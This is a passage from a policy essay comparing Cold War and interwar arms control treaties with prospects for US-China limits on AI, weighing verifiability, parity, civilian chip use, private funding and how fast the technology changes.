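China also had less to lose by stopping these talks than it would in AI. It holds that the time for negotiation has not come because its nuclear forces are, as a spokesman quoted by Cooper put it, "far from being on par" with those of the United States and Russia. Beijing had little wish to continue the talks, and Taiwan gave it a reason to break them off.

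China was also selective about linking talks to other disputes. The Geneva talks on AI took place two months before the suspension, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons came four months after it. If a dispute over Taiwan interrupted the AI dialogue, both countries would benefit from keeping the incident channel working, since misreading an AI accident would be most dangerous during a Taiwan crisis.

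### How far the cases carry over to AI

The successful treaties limited things that governments could count. Hughes could list battleships by name, and the ABM Treaty allowed 100 launchers at each site. Inspectors could also count chips, with more effort, but they could not count copies of a model or improvements in algorithms.

The two sides were also close to parity in the Cold War cases that succeeded, at least in what they agreed to limit. Maurer says this rough equality let American leaders call their terms fair even when the details favoured the United States. American and Chinese models may be close enough for that, but the two countries' chip stocks are not. Nuclear parity also made the commitment problem milder than the one Aschenbrenner expects with AI, because neither side could gain as much by cheating in secret.

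A larger difference is that AI chips have civilian uses. SS-20 missiles had no commercial use, so destroying them did not deprive any company of a market. Banks, hospitals and software firms use the same chips that train frontier models. Among the five cases, only the Baruch Plan tried to control a technology from which people expected great civilian benefits, and it proposed to put the dangerous plants under international management. Few governments would accept the equivalent for AI data centres.

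AI is also funded differently. Congress did not want to pay for Pacific bases or for most of Safeguard, which made it easier for Hughes to give up the first and Nixon the second. Private companies pay for most American AI development, and a president who offered to limit it would be giving up something its owners very much want to build.

AI also changes faster than these negotiations moved. The ABM Treaty came five years after Johnson's first proposal, and the INF Treaty eight years after NATO's decision. Even the naval treaty, signed in February 1922, took another 18 months to come into force, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). If new AI capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in five years, so a ceiling that looked strict when talks began might be meaningless by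 the time they ended. A ratio like the one Hughes proposed would stay meaningful for longer, but either China would have to accept a fixed position behind the United States or the United States would have to accept parity.
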